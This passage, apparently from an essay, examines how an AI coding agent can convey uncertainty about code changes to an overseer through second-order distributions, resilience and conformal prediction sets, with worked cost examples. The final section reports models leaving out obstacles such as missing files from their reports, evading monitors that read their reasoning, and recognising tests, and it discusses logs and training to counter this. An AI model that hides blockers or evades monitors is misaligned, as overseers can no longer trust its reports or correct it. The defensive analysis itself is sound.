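B: 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.7

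| Action | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept immediately | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Order a full review | 2 | 2 |
| Check, then decide | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The overseer should accept change A immediately and check change B. Checking A is useless because the overseer would accept it whatever the result. Checking B is worthwhile if the check costs less than 1.2. An overseer who sees only "0.92" can't tell the two changes apart.

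The overseer needs to know how far the check could move the estimate and how likely each move is. A second-order distribution gives exactly this information, as the chance of each possible revised probability, while a range only suggests it. Suppose a third change, C, also has a probability of 0.92 and a range of 0.60 to 1.00, but the check has a 0.9 chance of leaving C at 0.92, a 0.02 chance of lowering it to 0.60 and a 0.08 chance of raising it to 1.00. Checking C first costs 1.78 on average, so the overseer should accept it without checking. B and C therefore call for different actions, even though they have the same single probability and the same range.

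The extra information is most valuable when changes like A and B are mixed. If a quarter of an agent's changes are like B and the rest are like A, an overseer who sees only 0.92 has an average loss of 1.6, whether they accept everything or check everything. An overseer who can tell the changes apart has an average loss of about 1.38. If nearly all the changes are like A, an overseer can do almost as well by accepting everything, and if nearly all are like B, by checking everything.

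The overseer can also test whether a second-order report is consistent. The probabilities the agent might hold after a check, weighted by their chances, must average out to its current probability. If an agent reports 0.92 but expects the check to move its estimate to either 0.50 or 0.90, the report is inconsistent, because the average can't exceed 0.90 and the agent should already have lowered its estimate.

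Such reports are also easier to reward than ranges. If an agent gives a 0.2 chance that the check will show less than 0.9, the overseer can observe the result, so a developer can apply the Brier score to the forecast. The result must not depend on the agent, since an agent that revises its own estimate can make its forecast come true. The overseer also has to check some changes like A at random to find out whether the forecasts for them were right.

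The spread also matters when many changes share the same doubt. Suppose an agent submits ten changes, each with a reported 0.92 chance of being safe, and all of them rely on one undocumented feature of the payment system. The feature has a 0.8 chance of working as the agent thinks, in which case every change is safe. Otherwise, each change has an independent 0.6 chance of being safe. The overseer should expect 0.8 incidents on average, the same as if the doubts were unrelated, but the chance of three or more incidents is about 17% rather than 4%. This difference matters a lot if three outages in a day would lose the shop its biggest customer, but not if the costs of incidents simply add up.

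### What maximin does with the same ranges

Suppose the agent reports only ranges, 0.90 to 0.94 for A and 0.60 to 1.00 for B, and the overseer follows maximin. For A, accepting has a worst-case cost of 2, the same as a review, so the two options tie. For B, accepting has a worst-case cost of 8, so the overseer orders a full review, which costs 2, almost three times the average cost of checking first.

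An overseer using maximin never orders the quick check here, even if they know it is available. In the worst case, the check shows 0.60 and the overseer has to order the review anyway, for a total of 2.3. Maximin gives no weight to the more likely result, which would make the review unnecessary.

A defender of ranges could use minimax regret instead. An option's regret is its cost minus what the overseer's cost would have been if they had known the better-informed probability from the start, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For B, the regret could reach 6 for accepting and 2 for a review, but it never exceeds 0.3 for the check. For A, accepting never has any regret. The overseer therefore checks B and accepts A, which is right in both cases, without knowing any of the chances. Under this rule the overseer would also check C, but that mistake costs only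 0.18.

Ranges can therefore lead to good decisions about checking if the overseer uses a suitable rule. Maximin still suits an overseer who doesn't trust the agent's figure of 0.2 at all and wants to guarantee an average loss of no more than 2.

### Resilience or imprecision

Forecasters also have to decide how to convey that a number is shaky. In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis urged them to use resilience instead of imprecision. The forum's *Credal resilience* defines a belief as more resilient the less we expect new evidence to change it. Unlike B's 0.92, A's is resilient to the quick check.

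People who are unsure of an estimate of 0.92 often say "about 0.9" or "fairly likely" to avoid sounding too confident. This discards part of the estimate and barely describes their doubt. An agent that rounds both 0.92 and 0.88 to "about 0.9" hides the difference between a change the overseer should accept and one that needs review. Rounding errors also build up. If ten independent steps each have a 0.98 chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 0.82, but rounding each one to the nearest tenth makes success look certain.

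The agent could instead keep the exact number and describe the doubt separately, as in "0.92, but running last week's payments through the change would move this to 0.60 or 1.00". If no outcome will ever settle the question, it can say how far the estimate of a better judge, such as an experienced engineer, might differ from its own.

The report has to specify which evidence the belief is resilient to, because a belief can be resilient to one check and not to another. An agent might know that repeating its own tests would leave B at 0.92, while checking last week's payments would either settle the matter or reveal a serious doubt. The overseer should then skip the repeat tests, even if they are easy to run.

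In 2022 Lewis applied the idea to when to stop deliberating, arguing that this should depend on resilience rather than certainty. For example, A still has an 8% chance of causing an incident, but the overseer has no reason to keep studying it if no easy check would change the decision.

Reports that include resilience take longer to write and read. The exact probability may also mislead readers who overlook the resilience, since they may assume that an agent reporting 0.92 knows more than one reporting 0.9.

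Levi and Joyce's case for imprecise beliefs suggests a deeper objection. If the evidence is too weak to support 0.92 over 0.85, it is probably also too weak to support a 0.2 chance that the check will show 0.60. The agent would have replaced one arbitrary number with several, and anyone who doubted the 0.2 could ask for a distribution over that too.

The decision about B hardly depends on the exact figure. Checking first would still be the best option if the chance of the check showing 0.60 were anywhere from 0.05 to 0.85, and the check otherwise showed 1.00. But this answer works only when the agent can say roughly what a check might show. An agent that has never encountered a payment system may have no idea, and a range expresses this more clearly.

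A belief can also be resilient without good evidence behind it. Suppose the only records of an old server are gone and nobody can ever find out whether it had a certain bug. Someone who knows nothing else about the server might give the bug a probability of 0.5. That belief is completely resilient, since no evidence will arrive to change it, but nothing supports it. A supporter of ranges would want the report to convey that lack of support. This information wouldn't change the decision of an overseer who only wants the lowest average loss, because there is no check to order, but it matters to one who will accept a higher average loss to avoid unknown odds.

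### Prediction sets

Some questions, such as what caused a bug, have many possible answers. A model can respond to them with a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers like those Jiang and colleagues turned into vaguer claims. Hullman and colleagues describe split conformal prediction, the usual way to build such a list. Suppose a company has records of 99 past bugs with known causes and wants its lists to contain the true cause at least 90% of the time.

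1. For each past bug, the developer subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A high score means that the model thought the true cause unlikely.
2. The developer sorts the scores and finds the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new bug, the list includes every cause with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every cause to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

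If the model gives 0.50 to the database, 0.30 to the cache, 0.16 to the network and 0.04 to a corrupted backup, the list contains every cause except the backup. If the new bug comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the list has at least a 90% chance of including that cause. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

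The guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average over many cases, so the lists may do worse for bugs in the payment system than for other bugs. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers have wrongly described such lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Developers can guarantee the rate separately for chosen groups of cases, but this requires more data.

For a yes-or-no question, a prediction set gives the overseer less information than a probability does. With a cut-off of 0.15, the set for "is this change safe?" would contain only "safe" whether the probability of "safe" was 0.92 or 0.87, but the overseer should accept the change at 0.92 and have it reviewed at 0.87. The cut-off comes from the chosen rate of 90%, not from the harm errors do and the effort reviews take, so it matches the overseer's threshold only by chance.

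A longer list is hard to act on because it doesn't show which answers are more likely. Suppose an engineer knows that the database causes half of all bugs, the cache 30% and the network 20%, and receives a 95% list containing only the cache and the network. Hullman and colleagues set out several ways to use such a list, which lead to different beliefs:

| How the engineer uses the list | Database | Cache | Network |
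|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 95% between the listed causes by their usual frequency | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Treats the listed causes as equally likely | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recalls that past lists like this one meant the network 80% of the time | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Only the last of these is sound, and it relies on the record of past lists, not on the 95% guarantee. Splitting the 95% treats an average rate as if it applied to this particular list. Hullman and colleagues conclude that, for someone who just wants the lowest average loss, nobody can name a single best way to use a prediction set.

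Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues about a cautious person who knows only the list of answers and how often such lists contain the truth. Kiyani and colleagues proved that if this person wants to limit the loss in, say, 90% of cases, whatever process produced the data, the best strategy is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome across the listed answers is least bad.

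Suppose the list contains the cache and the network. Repairing the cache carries a loss of 1 if the cache is at fault and 6 if it isn't, while undoing the whole release carries a loss of 3 in either case. An engineer following maximin would undo the release. If the engineer knew that the cache was at fault with probability 0.8 and the network with probability 0.2, they would repair the cache, for an average loss of 2.

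Maximin over a list is also less cautious than it sounds, because it considers only the listed answers. An overseer who plans for the worst listed cause would not consider the corrupted backup, which has a probability of 0.04 and isn't on the list. If overlooking it would cause a loss of 200, the expected loss from that risk alone is 8.

### Trials of prediction sets

Trials suggest that prediction sets can help people despite these problems. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. Straitouri and colleagues designed the system so that experts wouldn't have to judge when to trust the model (Paat and Shen, 2025, *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*). But an expert who must choose from the set can't be right more often than the set contains the right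 answer. If the sets contain it 90% of the time, an engineer who would be right 93% of the time alone would do worse using them.

Paat and Shen extended the method to teams. Their program gives priority to experts whose first choice is in the set and who are usually right about the kind of image in question, then combines those experts' answers. In tests on two collections of images, it did better than choosing experts at random. But these were simulations based on labels people had given earlier, without seeing any sets. Paat and Shen assumed that removing some options would leave the relative chances of the others unchanged. Under that assumption, if an engineer facing a network fault would blame the network 50% of the time, the cache 30% and the database 20%, removing the database from the list would raise the network's share to 62.5%. Real engineers might respond differently if the database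 were missing.

People use prediction sets in different ways. In a 2024 image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues, recounted by Hullman and colleagues, some participants chose a label and then checked whether the set contained it. Others read the set before looking closely at the image. In interviews by Lu and colleagues in 2022, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. These clinicians cared more about whether the set contained a particular serious condition than about which answer was most likely.

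None of this shows that sets are better than calibrated probabilities, since anyone with the probabilities can derive a set from them and also see which answer in it is most likely. The better argument for sets is practical. The data needed to calibrate a model's probabilities grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, according to Hullman and colleagues, and people have limited attention. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had about 1,000 labels to choose from, so a small set could save them a lot of work. An engineer facing forty possible causes of a bug might benefit similarly.

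### What the overseer knows and the agent doesn't

Engineers often know things that an agent can't see, and a calibrated probability may then mislead them. Suppose that for a tenth of the changes marked 0.92, the payment company is about to update its own system, which only the overseer knows. Those changes are safe 47% of the time and the others 97% of the time, so the agent's 0.92 is calibrated. An overseer who relies on it accepts everything, at an average cost of 1.6. If the overseer orders reviews for the affected changes and accepts the rest, the average falls to

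0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74

To combine the two kinds of knowledge, the overseer has to know what the agent has already considered. If the agent had already allowed for the update, lowering the number again could lead to an unnecessary review. A report that lists the main facts behind the number helps avoid this.

Hullman and colleagues suggest aiming for a probability that is calibrated for every combination of the human's estimate and the model's. A company could have engineers write down their own estimates before they see the agent's, then record how often changes were safe for each pair of estimates. Ten levels for each estimate would give 100 pairs, so the company would need a long record.

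### Obstacles the agent leaves out

An agent can also know something that its reported probability doesn't show. Suppose it couldn't find the file containing the refund tests, so it skipped them and reported 0.92. That number would be perfectly calibrated if 92% of changes with skipped refund tests turned out to be safe. But the overseer doesn't learn that someone could find the file at a cost of 0.3, and that the tests would then move the probability to 0.60 or 1.00. As with change B, the overseer accepts the change at an average cost of 1.6, when finding the file first would have lowered the average cost to 0.7.

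OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

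Better confidence reports wouldn't solve this problem. A range of 0.60 to 1.00 might prompt the overseer to ask what was wrong, but the overseer wouldn't learn about the file from a range or a degree of truth. Reading the agent's reasoning may help, but OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon be of little value in the cases that matter most, although he thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

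Asking directly does help. The instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. An overseer can similarly ask for a list of everything the agent tried and failed to do, then compare it with an automatic log of the agent's commands. The log will include a failed attempt to open a file whether or not the agent mentions it. Developers can also remove files during training and reward the agent for reporting that they are missing. The developers know which files they removed, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's impression. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so the missing files would have to look like ordinary accidents.
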